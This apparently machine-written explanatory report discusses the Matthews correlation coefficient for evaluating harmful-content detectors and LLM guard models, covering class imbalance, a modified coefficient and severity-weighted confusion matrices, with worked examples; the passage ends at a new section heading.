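# Severity-weighted Matthews correlation for judging harmful-content classifiers

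## What is the Matthews correlation, and why weight it by severity?

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a score for yes-or-no classifiers, calculated as the correlation between a classifier's decisions and the true labels. A value of 1 means every decision was right, −1 means every decision was wrong, and 0 means the decisions matched the labels no better than chance. Researchers often recommend it when one class is rare. A severity-weighted version counts each case in proportion to the harm at stake, instead of counting all cases equally as the ordinary coefficient does.

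Harmful-content detectors, which label content harmful or benign, usually work where harm is rare. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) assembled 18,134 prompts from Taiwanese sources. Of these, 7.18% are unsafe, which they describe as close to the share in real conversations between people and chatbots.

Many of these detectors are guard models, which check the text going into or coming out of a large language model. An input guard such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma reads the user's prompt before the language model receives it, so the system can block the request or show a warning. An output guard reads the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) explains that a system may need both because a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can lead to an answer that starts describing a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The paper's guard scores the answer word-piece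 by word-piece as the model produces it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

Other detectors moderate what people post, such as reader comments on newspaper articles. Some are hosted services, such as Google Jigsaw's Perspective API. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as insult or threat, and the customer picks the threshold above which a comment counts as harmful.

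A detector of either kind can miss a harmful item or raise a false alarm on a benign one. Misses expose people to harmful content, while false alarms block legitimate content and make the product worse to use (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *TRACE*). Detectors differ widely in which error they make more often. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

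### Four counts and the usual scores

Every score in this area starts from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts items by their true label and the classifier's decision. In an invented example, Detector C screens 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Harmful is the positive class, so a harmful item that the detector flags is a "true positive" and one it misses is a "false negative".

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
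|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 hits (TP) | 20 misses (FN) | 100 |
| Benign | 9 false alarms (FP) | 891 correct passes (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The common measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p) | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 0.100 |
| Share flagged (q) | share of all items that the detector flags | (TP + FP) / all | 0.089 |
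| Recall | share of harmful items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 |
| False-positive rate | share of benign items that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.010 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.899 |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 0.971 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.847 |

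Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. Detector C scores 0.971, but a detector that flags nothing would score 0.90 on the same items, because 900 of them are benign. A real product has produced a similar result. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested several services on 1,592 comments from German online newspapers, 329 of them hate speech. With its threshold at 0.8, the Perspective API flagged seven comments, six of them correctly, and its accuracy was 0.80. Flagging nothing would have given 0.79 (own calculation from the published counts).

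F1 avoids that problem, since a detector with no hits scores zero. But its formula leaves out correct passes, as Powers (2020) stresses in *Evaluation*. Suppose Detector C had raised its nine false alarms on 100 benign items instead of 900. Its false-positive rate would be 0.09 rather than 0.01, a difference that anyone running it on ordinary traffic would quickly notice, but its F1 would still be 0.847. F1 also depends on which class we call positive. If benign were the positive class, Detector C's original 1,000 decisions would score 0.984.

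### What the field reports

F1 is still the usual score for guard models. Wu and colleagues compare 18 of them by F1 and call it "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, rank guards by F1 on ten public benchmarks, and Lenin and colleagues report a macro F1 of 83.6 out of 100 on six as their main result. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports recall and the false-positive rate beside F1, and notes that this choice follows earlier work. Work on platforms also uses F1. For example, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) judges yes-or-no decisions by accuracy and F1.

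"F1" can refer to more than one quantity, which makes scores from different papers harder to compare than they look. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) uses three versions. Its "harm-F1" is F1 with unsafe content as the positive class, its "macro-F1" averages harm-F1 with the F1 of the safe class, and its "combined-F1" applies the harm-F1 formula to a different pool of items. On one of its robustness tests, macro-F1 is 0.866 and harm-F1 is 0.852. The gap would be wider for Detector C, where the same decisions would give a macro-F1 of 0.915 and a harm-F1 of 0.847.

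Researchers in the field know that a single score hides whether a classifier's errors are mostly false alarms or misses. In Hu's results, the open model Qwen2.5-32B and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini have almost the same macro-F1, 0.863 and 0.853. But Qwen2.5-32B raises false alarms on 18.6% of benign items and misses 8.7% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini raises false alarms on 9.7% and misses 19.4%. The operators of a children's forum and a medical chatbot would probably choose different models. Researchers commonly address this by reporting error rates next to F1. *ExpGuard* (2026), on guards for finance, healthcare and law, reports the false-negative rate as well as the recall a guard reaches with false alarms limited to 1% or 5% of safe items.

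MCC seldom appears in this literature, but Weber and colleagues used it. The moderators who had labelled their data wanted as few misses as possible, because people would review the comments anyway and a false alarm would do little harm. Weber and colleagues therefore chose the F2 score, a relative of F1 that gives recall twice the weight of precision, and averaged it with a rescaled MCC so that the result would not favour recall too heavily. The Perspective API at the 0.8 threshold found six hateful comments out of 329. Its accuracy was 0.80, but its MCC was 0.11, which describes that performance much better.

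### The coefficient and a useful identity

In terms of the four counts, the coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The numerator is the product of the two counts of correct decisions minus the product of the two counts of errors. The four sums under the root are the row and column totals of the confusion matrix. For Detector C, the numerator is 80 × 891 − 9 × 20 = 71,100 and the denominator is √(89 × 100 × 900 × 911), or about 85,423, so the MCC is 0.832. It stays the same if benign becomes the positive class, but falls to 0.714 in the variant with only 100 benign items, where F1 did not change.

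This form is convenient for computing MCC but hard to interpret. A clearer form comes from the fact that MCC is an ordinary correlation between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1. The first variable is 1 for a harmful item, and the second is 1 for a flagged item. Their means are p and q. A 0-or-1 variable with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so the standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)).

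The covariance is the share of items that are both harmful and flagged, minus the share one would expect if flags fell at random:

covariance = recall × p − p × q = p × (recall − q)

The share flagged is itself a mixture of hits and false alarms:

q = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Putting this expression for q into the bracket turns recall − q into (1 − p) × (recall − false-positive rate). The covariance is therefore p(1 − p) × (recall − false-positive rate), and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

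**MCC = (recall − false-positive rate) × √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ]**

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) contains a formula that starts from the error counts and rearranges to the same expression. For Detector C, the difference is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 and the root is √(0.0900 / 0.0811) = 1.054, so their product is 0.832, as before.

Recall minus the false-positive rate, which Powers calls informedness, measures how much more likely the detector is to flag a harmful item than a benign one. It is zero for a detector that flags items at random, whatever proportion it flags, and neither rate depends on how many harmful items the test set contains.

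The make-up of the test set affects the MCC through the root, which compares the spread of the true labels with the spread of the decisions. The root equals 1 when the detector flags exactly as many items as are harmful, in which case precision and recall are also equal. The product q(1 − q) is largest when the detector flags half of all items. So where harm is rare, the root is above 1 for a detector that flags less than the true share, as Detector C does, and well below 1 for one that flags far too much. Two detectors with equal informedness can therefore have different MCCs on the same data.

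The identity also lets readers calculate the MCC from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence, since these three numbers determine q. Papers on guard models often give them without the underlying counts, so readers can usually work out an MCC that a paper didn't report.

If a detector flags nothing, its q is zero, so the denominator is zero and the MCC is undefined. The same happens when a detector flags everything. The convention is to set the score to 0 in both cases. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, justify this by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number ε and letting it shrink. With ε hits and ε false alarms on Detector C's items, the numerator is about 800ε, while the denominator shrinks only as fast as √ε, so the ratio goes to 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark that uses MCC as the main score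 for its grammar task, still applies the convention to any model that gives the same answer every time. An MCC of 0 is the score most people would want for the detector that flags nothing, even though its accuracy is 0.90.

### Where the coefficient came from

The British statistician Udny Yule described what is now called the Matthews correlation in 1912, as a measure of association between two attributes, and it became known as the phi coefficient. The biochemist Brian Matthews introduced it again in 1975 to compare the predicted structure of a protein with the observed one. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no prediction, points out that the two definitions are identical.

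Pierre Baldi and colleagues proposed the Matthews correlation as a standard measure for machine learning in 2000, and the US Food and Drug Administration later made it the main score in large projects on the quality of genetic data. Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that all scientific fields should prefer it to accuracy and F1 for yes-or-no classification. They based their case largely on how it behaves when one class is much larger than the other, but other researchers dispute their claim about that behavior.

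### Why count some cases for more

None of the formulas above accounts for what an item said. Suppose Detector C's 100 harmful items are 90 insults and 10 credible threats of violence. One detector misses 20 insults and catches every threat. Another misses all 10 threats and 10 insults. Almost anyone responsible for a platform would prefer the first, but both have 80 hits and 20 misses. If both also raise nine false alarms, they have the same confusion matrix, with an F1 of 0.847 and an MCC of 0.832.

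The ordinary coefficient penalizes errors without regard to harm. Based on the totals in the table, one more miss would lower Detector C's MCC by about 0.006, and one more false alarm would lower it by about 0.005. These figures would be the same whether the missed item was a rude word or a bomb threat.

Real test sets have this problem. Weber and colleagues use a definition of hate speech that covers vulgar language, insults, harassment and threats, all under one label. They could not have told from their scores whether the six comments that Perspective caught were the worst of the 329 or the mildest.

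Information about severity often exists but is lost before scoring. The written policy behind HaloGuard 2.0 sorts harms into four risk tiers, but the guard outputs only safe or unsafe. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set of 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, each labelled safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. But the paper tunes its system's thresholds by weighing recall on violating posts against false alarms on safe ones, so a high-risk post counts no more than a low-risk one in that tuning.

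The guard model Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. To compare it with guards that use only two labels, Chu and colleagues had to count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe roughly tripled the model's false-positive rate. The score therefore reflected a choice about how much borderline content matters, but that choice could not be adjusted by degrees.

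Weights make such choices explicit. Each item adds a weight that reflects its severity to the confusion matrix, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. *Weighted MCC* (Cortez and Krishnamoorthy, 2025) defines a version of the coefficient for individually weighted cases. Its motivating examples are far from content moderation: plots of land that differ in area, and pixels in a self-driving car's camera image, where a mistake at the edge of the road matters more than one in the middle.

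The closest work in a safety setting comes from robotics. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each navigation failure a cost based on its consequences. It then reports recall on the costly failures alone (near-misses and collisions), the share of total failure cost that the classifier intercepts, and an F1 in which each hit or miss counts as one plus its cost. This F1 closely resembles a severity-weighted MCC, but like any F1, it leaves out the correct passes.

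Nobody appears to have published a test of a severity-weighted MCC on harmful-content detectors. Five further searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found none. Evidence on whether the idea works therefore has to come from the algebra, from fields that already weight their cases, and from recalculating the published results of detector papers. In the algebra, extra weight on harmful items changes recall, as intended, but it can also change p and q in the identity. That can change the behaviour on rare classes that led people to recommend the coefficient.

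## Is the Matthews correlation robust to class imbalance before weights are added?

The Matthews correlation is robust to class imbalance in the sense that a detector cannot earn a high score just by giving nearly every item the label of the larger class. It is not robust in the other sense people may intend, because the score and the choice of detector based on it can change as harmful items become rarer. This effect is large at the low prevalences where many moderation systems work.

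The literature often fails to distinguish the two. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls MCC "a robust statistical metric addressing class imbalance". It lists precision, negative predictive value, accuracy and F1 as measures that depend on prevalence, but omits MCC, which also depends on it.

### No credit for picking the larger class

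Chicco and Jurman argued for the MCC using six invented confusion matrices of 100 patients each. In the best known, 91 patients are sick and 9 are healthy. The classifier labels almost everyone sick, so it finds 90 of the 91 sick patients and none of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. Recall is 0.989 and the false-positive rate is 1, so informedness, the difference between them, is slightly below zero. By the identity from the previous section, the MCC therefore can't be high at any class mix.

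In that example the positive class is the larger one, but harmful content is usually the smaller one. Another of the six matrices is closer to moderation: 11 patients are sick, and the classifier finds two of them and raises one false alarm. Accuracy is still 0.90, but F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31, so F1 also shows that the classifier is poor. When harm is rare, this argument is therefore strong against accuracy but much weaker against F1. The argument against F1 is stronger on test sets that are half harmful, which are common in this field. With 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, a classifier that flags 47 of the sick and 45 of the healthy has an F1 of 0.66 and an MCC of 0.07.

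The choice of measure can also change which classifier ranks first. Chicco and Jurman trained five classifiers to recognize colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people. A nearest-neighbour method ranked first by F1, with a recall of 0.92, but it correctly identified only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting ranked first by MCC, with a recall of 0.85, and correctly identified 69% of the healthy people. But each test set held only about a dozen people, so even averages over ten runs are weak evidence of how well the classifiers perform.

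Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, compared MCC with measures that treat the two classes evenly, including informedness and markedness. Informedness carries the same information as balanced accuracy on a different scale. Markedness measures how far a decision can be trusted, and equals precision plus the share of unflagged items that are benign, minus 1. When informedness is positive, MCC is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness. A high MCC therefore guarantees high recall, few false alarms among benign items, high precision, and few harmful items among those left unflagged. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these four, and when harm is rare, the one it does not guarantee is precision.

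Chicco and colleagues give an example with 101 positive cases among 100,001. The classifier finds 100 of them and raises 5,000 false alarms, so recall is 0.99 and the false-positive rate is 0.05. Informedness is 0.94, which looks excellent, but only 2% of the flags are correct, and MCC is 0.136. They warn against reading that low MCC as near-random guessing. A flagged case is 19 times as likely to be positive as a case picked at random, and an unflagged case is almost certainly negative, so the classifier could still serve as a first screen.

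They prefer MCC only if positive and negative cases matter equally, a condition that later advocates of MCC tend to omit. They suggest F1 where positive cases matter more. Anyone who wants to weight harmful items by severity has already decided that the two classes don't matter equally.

### One detector at several prevalences

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a test for whether a measure depends on prevalence. The test holds recall and the false-positive rate fixed, changes only the mix of the two classes, and checks whether the measure's value changes. Informedness and balanced accuracy stay the same because they depend only on those two rates, but MCC changes. The table applies the test to a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 on 10,000 items (own calculation).

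| Prevalence | Hits | False alarms | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 2,250 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 99 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The score barely moves between prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1. This may explain part of MCC's reputation for robustness, since a researcher who tried only moderate imbalance would find nothing wrong. The score begins to fall when the number of false alarms approaches the number of hits. As prevalence falls, hits shrink in proportion to it, while false alarms stay close to 1% of all items. For this detector, the two are equal at a prevalence of about 0.011. To keep an MCC of 0.89 at a prevalence of 0.01 with the same recall, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.01 to roughly 0.001.

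The prevalence at which MCC starts to fall depends on the classifier. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) examined a weaker classifier, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, across prevalences from 0.01 to 0.99. Its MCC is 0.60 when the classes are equal, 0.41 at a prevalence of 0.1, and 0.15 at 0.01 (own calculation from those rates). A high false-positive rate can therefore lower MCC at the prevalences where many moderation systems operate.

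Comparisons between test sets can go wrong as a result. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, one paper reports a classifier that gets 70% of each class right on a balanced test set, for an MCC of 0.4. Another reports a classifier that gets 80% of each class right on a set with 5% positives, for an MCC of 0.3. The second classifier is better on both classes and would have scored 0.6 on the balanced set. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives a chemistry example in which a model predicts whether compounds are active. Discarding the half of an invented test set that the model is unfit to judge raises recall from 0.68 to 0.71, and raises the share of inactive compounds the model gets right from 0.85 to 0.89. But MCC falls from 0.520 to 0.377, because the prevalence of active compounds rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

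Guesné and colleagues propose a balanced MCC for such comparisons, computed from the two rates as if prevalence were 0.5. In the chemistry example, the balanced MCC rises from 0.538 to 0.610, in line with the rates. However, it loses what the 2021 paper valued, because a score computed at a prevalence of 0.5 reveals little about precision at 0.01. Luque and colleagues faced the same conflict in a 2019 analysis. *Mind your prevalence!* reports that they found informedness and the geometric mean of the two class rates the most robust to imbalance. *SoftMCC* (2026) reports that they preferred MCC where the measure has to reflect errors as well as successes.

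Even informedness is independent of prevalence only if the labels are correct, as Foody points out. Suppose that 10% of items are truly positive and that one reference label in ten is wrong, at random. Half of the items labelled positive are then really negative. A classifier with a true recall of 0.80 and a true MCC of 0.41 will appear to have a recall of 0.50 and an MCC of 0.26 (own calculation from Foody's equations). If 30% of items were truly positive, the same label errors would lower the apparent recall only to 0.68.

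### Which detector comes out on top

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, show that the Matthews correlation does not fall equally with prevalence for every detector, so class imbalance can change how detectors rank. They also object to judging measures by applying them to ready-made confusion matrices, as Chicco and Jurman do in their six examples. People use a measure to set a detector's threshold or to choose between models, so Holzmann and Klar ask which classifier has the highest score.

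Holzmann and Klar express a detector's threshold as a density ratio, which is how many times more common items like the one being judged are among harmful content than among benign content. A threshold of 1 flags every item that is more typical of harmful content, while a threshold of 20 flags only items that are at least 20 times more typical of it. The ratio doesn't depend on prevalence, so if the best threshold moves when only prevalence changes, the shift is due to the measure.

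Their theorem covers any measure that rises with recall and with specificity, the share of benign items left unflagged. If a best classifier exists, and it neither catches nor misses the whole of a class, it flags the items whose density ratio exceeds

δ* = (gain in the measure per unit of specificity) / (gain in the measure per unit of recall)

with both gains taken at the best classifier itself. The fraction is an exchange rate. If a small improvement in specificity adds ten times as much to the score as an equal improvement in recall, the best classifier will demand a density ratio of ten before it flags anything.

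Holzmann and Klar call a measure robust to class imbalance if this exchange rate stays below some fixed number for every prevalence up to one half and every combination of recall and specificity. This bound guarantees a minimum recall for the best classifier. If the number is 6, the best classifier will always flag items with a density ratio above 6, however rare harm becomes, so its recall cannot drop below the share of harmful items with ratios above 6.

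MCC has no such limit. When harm is very rare and the false-positive rate is low, its exchange rate is approximately recall divided by twice the false-positive rate (own simplification of their formula). At a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the exchange rate is 250, so a small reduction in the false-positive rate raises the score about 250 times as much as an equal gain in recall. This ratio grows as the false-positive rate falls.

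To see how much this matters, Holzmann and Klar simulated 100,000 cases from two normal distributions with the same spread, a well-behaved textbook setting. They fitted a logistic regression and searched for the threshold with the highest MCC, then repeated this as prevalence fell from 0.3 to 0.01, keeping the two distributions fixed. The last two columns of the table describe a modified MCC, explained below.

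| Prevalence | Density ratio required, MCC | Recall, MCC | Specificity, MCC | Recall, modified MCC | Specificity, modified MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.025 | 12.5 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 19.7 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The classifier with the highest MCC finds about three quarters of the positive cases at a prevalence of 0.3 but fewer than a third at 0.01, although the positive cases are no harder to recognize. Tuning a moderation system for MCC at the lower prevalence would therefore produce a detector that misses most harmful items because they are rare.

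The decline eventually stops. Once false alarms far outnumber hits, the share of items flagged is almost equal to the false-positive rate. Prevalence then enters the MCC formula only as a multiplier that lowers every detector's score by the same proportion, so it no longer affects which threshold is best. In this simulation, the required density ratio would level off at about 110, with a recall of about 0.09 (own calculation). F1's best threshold keeps rising as prevalence falls. For the same two distributions, it is about 19 at a prevalence of 0.01 and 1,500 at one in a million. MCC is therefore the more robust of the two as prevalence approaches zero, though few moderators would be satisfied with a recall of 0.09.

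The same pattern appears in real data. Holzmann and Klar used records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom had fallen seriously behind on payments. They then removed four fifths of those borrowers at random, which cut prevalence to 1.4%. The recall of the classifier with the highest MCC on the test data fell from 0.48 to 0.12 for gradient boosting and from 0.54 to 0.25 for a random forest. In their simulations with heavy-tailed and skewed classes, the best threshold again rose steeply as prevalence approached zero.

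*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) tests lower event rates, from one case in a hundred to one in a million. For a moderately good model, the threshold with the highest MCC ranged from 0.532 to 0.992, nearly the same range as for F1. The paper concludes that the robustness others have found in MCC "does not extend to the rare-event limit".

### A modified coefficient

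The trouble comes from the denominator of MCC, which contains the spread of the detector's decisions, q(1 − q), where q is the share of items flagged. A detector that flags very little has a tiny spread, and dividing by a tiny number inflates its score. Holzmann and Klar add a constant d to that spread, so that it can never come close to zero, and rescale the result so that a perfect classifier still scores 1. In the notation of the previous section, their version is

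**modified MCC = (recall − false-positive rate) × √[ (d + p(1 − p)) / (d + q(1 − q)) ]**

With d = 0, the score is the ordinary MCC. As d grows, the root approaches 1 and the score approaches informedness, which does not depend on prevalence. The user sets how much prevalence counts by choosing d. Holzmann and Klar prove that the required density ratio never exceeds (1 + 2d)/(2d) at prevalences up to one half. This bound is 6 for d = 0.1 and 11 for d = 0.05.

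In the simulation with d = 0.1, recall fell only from 0.81 to 0.70, and the required density ratio never rose above 3. On the borrowers' data, gradient boosting had a recall of 0.55 after the cut in prevalence, compared with 0.12 under the ordinary MCC. For the detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the ordinary MCC drops from 0.89 to 0.65 as prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.01, while the modified MCC drops only from 0.89 to 0.86 (own calculation).

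The modified version also gives steadier thresholds on small test sets, which matters when harmful examples are scarce. At a prevalence of 0.025, Holzmann and Klar drew a thousand samples, each containing 2,000 cases and about 50 positives. The standard deviation of the best density ratio was 65% of its mean under MCC and 46% under the modified version. Matching the 46% figure with MCC required samples four times as large.

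The extra recall comes with more false alarms. Per 100,000 items at a prevalence of 0.01, the simulated classifier with the highest MCC finds 315 of the 1,000 positive cases and raises about 600 false alarms. The one with the highest modified MCC finds 704 and raises about 7,000. This amounts to between 16 and 17 more false alarms for each additional positive case found (own calculation from the published rates).

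Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and each measure implies a ratio. At a prevalence of 0.01, the classifier with the highest MCC flags a case once its probability of being positive reaches 0.166, which is the right threshold if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. Under the modified version, the threshold is 0.025, which is right if a miss is 39 times as bad. At a prevalence of 0.3, the ratios are only 1.3 and 1.8 (own calculation from the published thresholds). So MCC does weight misses more heavily when positives are rare, but not enough to keep recall up. Neither measure's ratios come from a judgement about harm, and d offers only an indirect way to adjust them. Expected cost, a rival measure, requires the user to state how bad each type of error is.

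### When prevalence belongs in the score

Defenders of MCC can reply that a measure ought to change with prevalence because a detector's usefulness does. When half of the content is harmful, the detector in the first table flags 4,550 items, and 99% of those flags are right. At a prevalence of 0.01, more than half of its flags are wrong. Moderators who review the queue would notice the difference, but a score that stayed at 0.89 would not reflect it. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) says that recall and specificity "only give a partial perspective" because prevalence does not affect them. Holzmann and Klar also accept part of the argument. They call it typically undesirable that the best density ratio for balanced accuracy is 1 at every prevalence.

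This is a good reply when the test set has the same prevalence as the traffic on which the detector will run, but often it does not. Chicco and colleagues note that prevalence in medical test sets is often arbitrary because it depends on how many healthy controls the researchers recruited. They say it may be best to ignore MCC in that case, and they recommend informedness for comparing results across datasets. *ESR Essentials* likewise advises readers to check whether prevalence in a study matches that of the target population.

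Benchmarks for harmful content have the same weakness, which can change how models rank. Half the items in Hu's moderation test, described in the previous section, were harmful. On such a mix, Qwen2.5-32B has an MCC of 0.73 and gpt-5.4-mini has 0.71. If both models kept their error rates on traffic that was 7.18% harmful, as in the Taiwanese prompts collected for *TWGuard*, Qwen2.5-32B would score 0.44 and gpt-5.4-mini 0.52 (own calculation). The order reverses once harmful items make up less than about 41% of the total, because Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flags nearly twice as many benign items. The balanced MCC would rank Qwen2.5-32B higher at any prevalence, so it would not help a platform with mostly benign traffic choose between them.

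A platform would do better to measure recall and the false-positive rate on the benchmark, then put its own prevalence into the formula. Severity weights need the same care, because they can change the weighted prevalence even when the content stays the same. The method assumes that the two rates are the same on live traffic as on the benchmark. If the benchmark's benign items are unusually hard, such as medical questions about poisons, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic will be lower, and the calculation will understate the detector's performance.

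The reply is also a better defense of the score than of the threshold. It is reasonable for a detector's MCC to fall from 0.89 to 0.65 when most of its flags become wrong. But this does not mean a platform should raise the threshold until the detector misses two thirds of harmful items, even if doing so produces the highest MCC on a perfectly representative test set. That choice depends on how much harm the missed items would do, which prevalence alone does not determine.

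## How do severity weights enter the coefficient?

Each item adds its severity weight, instead of 1, to one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A credible threat might add 100 and an insult 1. The weighted MCC is then calculated with the usual MCC formula, using these totals in place of the counts.

Cortez and Krishnamoorthy set out the definition in December 2025. For each item, t is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is benign, c is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, and w is its weight. Each cell of the confusion matrix is a sum over all items.

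| Cell | Sum over all items of | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted TP | w × t × c | weight of the harmful items that the detector flags |
| Weighted FN | w × t × (1 − c) | weight of the harmful items that it misses |
| Weighted FP | w × (1 − t) × c | weight of the benign items that it flags |
| Weighted TN | w × (1 − t) × (1 − c) | weight of the benign items that it passes |

Cortez and Krishnamoorthy require every weight to be positive. They prove that the score still lies between −1 and 1, and that small changes in the weights change it only slightly. If every weight is 1, the score is the ordinary MCC.

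The weighted score is also still a correlation. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights turns it into a probability, and the weighted MCC is the correlation between label and decision for an item drawn with those probabilities. The identity from the first section therefore holds with weighted versions of its parts:

**weighted MCC = (weighted recall − weighted false-positive rate) × √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ]**

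Weighted recall is the share of the total weight of harmful items that the detector flags, and the weighted false-positive rate is the corresponding share for benign items. The weighted prevalence p is the share of all weight that belongs to harmful items, and q is the share of all weight that the detector flags.

Software for this calculation existed before the formal definition. *matthews_corrcoef*, the MCC function in the Python library scikit-learn, has accepted a list of weights since version 0.18. A reviewer pointed this out to Cortez and Krishnamoorthy, who acknowledge it but say that, as far as they can see, nobody had formally presented the definitions. scikit-learn's *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* compares a whole-number weight to duplicating the item that many times. An item with a weight of 100 counts like 100 identical items that the detector gets either all right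 or all wrong.

### Two detectors on the same thousand items

In an invented example, a test set holds 900 benign items and 100 harmful ones, which are rated mild, serious or critical. Benign and mild items each have a weight of 1, serious items 10 and critical items 100. Detectors A and B each raise 18 false alarms but catch different harmful items.

| Tier | Items | Weight each | Total weight | Caught by A | Caught by B | Weight caught by A | Weight caught by B |
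|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 1 | 80 | 76 | 62 | 76 | 62 |
| Serious | 15 | 10 | 150 | 12 | 14 | 120 | 140 |
| Critical | 5 | 100 | 500 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| All harmful | 100 | – | 730 | 89 | 81 | 296 | 702 |

Detector A finds more harmful items than detector B, mostly because it recognizes mild ones well, but it misses four of the five critical items. B misses 18 mild items and one serious one. The next table gives both versions of each detector's confusion matrix and scores.

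| | A, unweighted | A, weighted | B, unweighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 89 | 296 | 81 | 702 |
| FN | 11 | 434 | 19 | 28 |
| FP | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| TN | 882 | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Recall | 0.890 | 0.405 | 0.810 | 0.962 |
| Precision | 0.832 | 0.943 | 0.818 | 0.975 |
| MCC | 0.844 | 0.486 | 0.794 | 0.943 |

For A, the weighted numerator is 296 × 882 − 18 × 434 = 253,260. The denominator is √(314 × 730 × 900 × 1,316), or about 521,045, which gives a weighted MCC of 0.49. For B, the numerator is 702 × 882 − 18 × 28 = 618,660 and the denominator is about 656,099, which gives 0.94. B therefore scores much higher than A on the weighted MCC, although A scores higher on the ordinary MCC, at 0.84 against 0.79.

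The identity explains the gap. Both detectors have a false-positive rate of 0.02, and weighting lowers recall minus that rate from 0.87 to 0.39 for A but raises it from 0.79 to 0.94 for B. The square-root factor is almost exactly 1 for B. It is 1.26 for A, because A flags only 19% of the total weight while harmful items hold 45%, so A's score is somewhat higher than its weighted recall would suggest.

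With severity weights, some errors change the coefficient much more than others. If B missed one of the critical items, its weighted MCC would drop from 0.94 to 0.82. Missing one more mild item or raising one more false alarm would lower it by about 0.001.

Cortez and Krishnamoorthy demonstrated the same effect with synthetic data. They generated true labels for 150 cases and gave the first 50 a weight of 1, the next 50 a weight of 100 and the last 50 a weight of 10,000. The predictions matched the true labels half the time outside a block of 50 consecutive cases, and always, half the time or never inside it. They moved this block along the list and averaged the scores of 100 samples at each position.

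The block's position did not affect the ordinary MCC. The weighted MCC stayed close to 0 until the block reached into the last third of the cases. It then rose if the predictions in the block were all right and fell towards −1 if they were all wrong. The last third held 99% of the total weight (own calculation), so the weighted score was nearly the ordinary MCC of those 50 cases. When every prediction was a coin flip, the weighted score also varied more than the ordinary one, as expected when a score depends almost entirely on a third of the data.

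The simulation confirms that the formula behaves as its definition implies, but it used no trained classifier or real content. It also assigned weights by position in the list, regardless of label. Severity weights, by contrast, go mainly to harmful items, which increases those items' share of the total weight. In the example of A and B, prevalence is 0.10 but weighted prevalence is 0.45.

### How the weights behave

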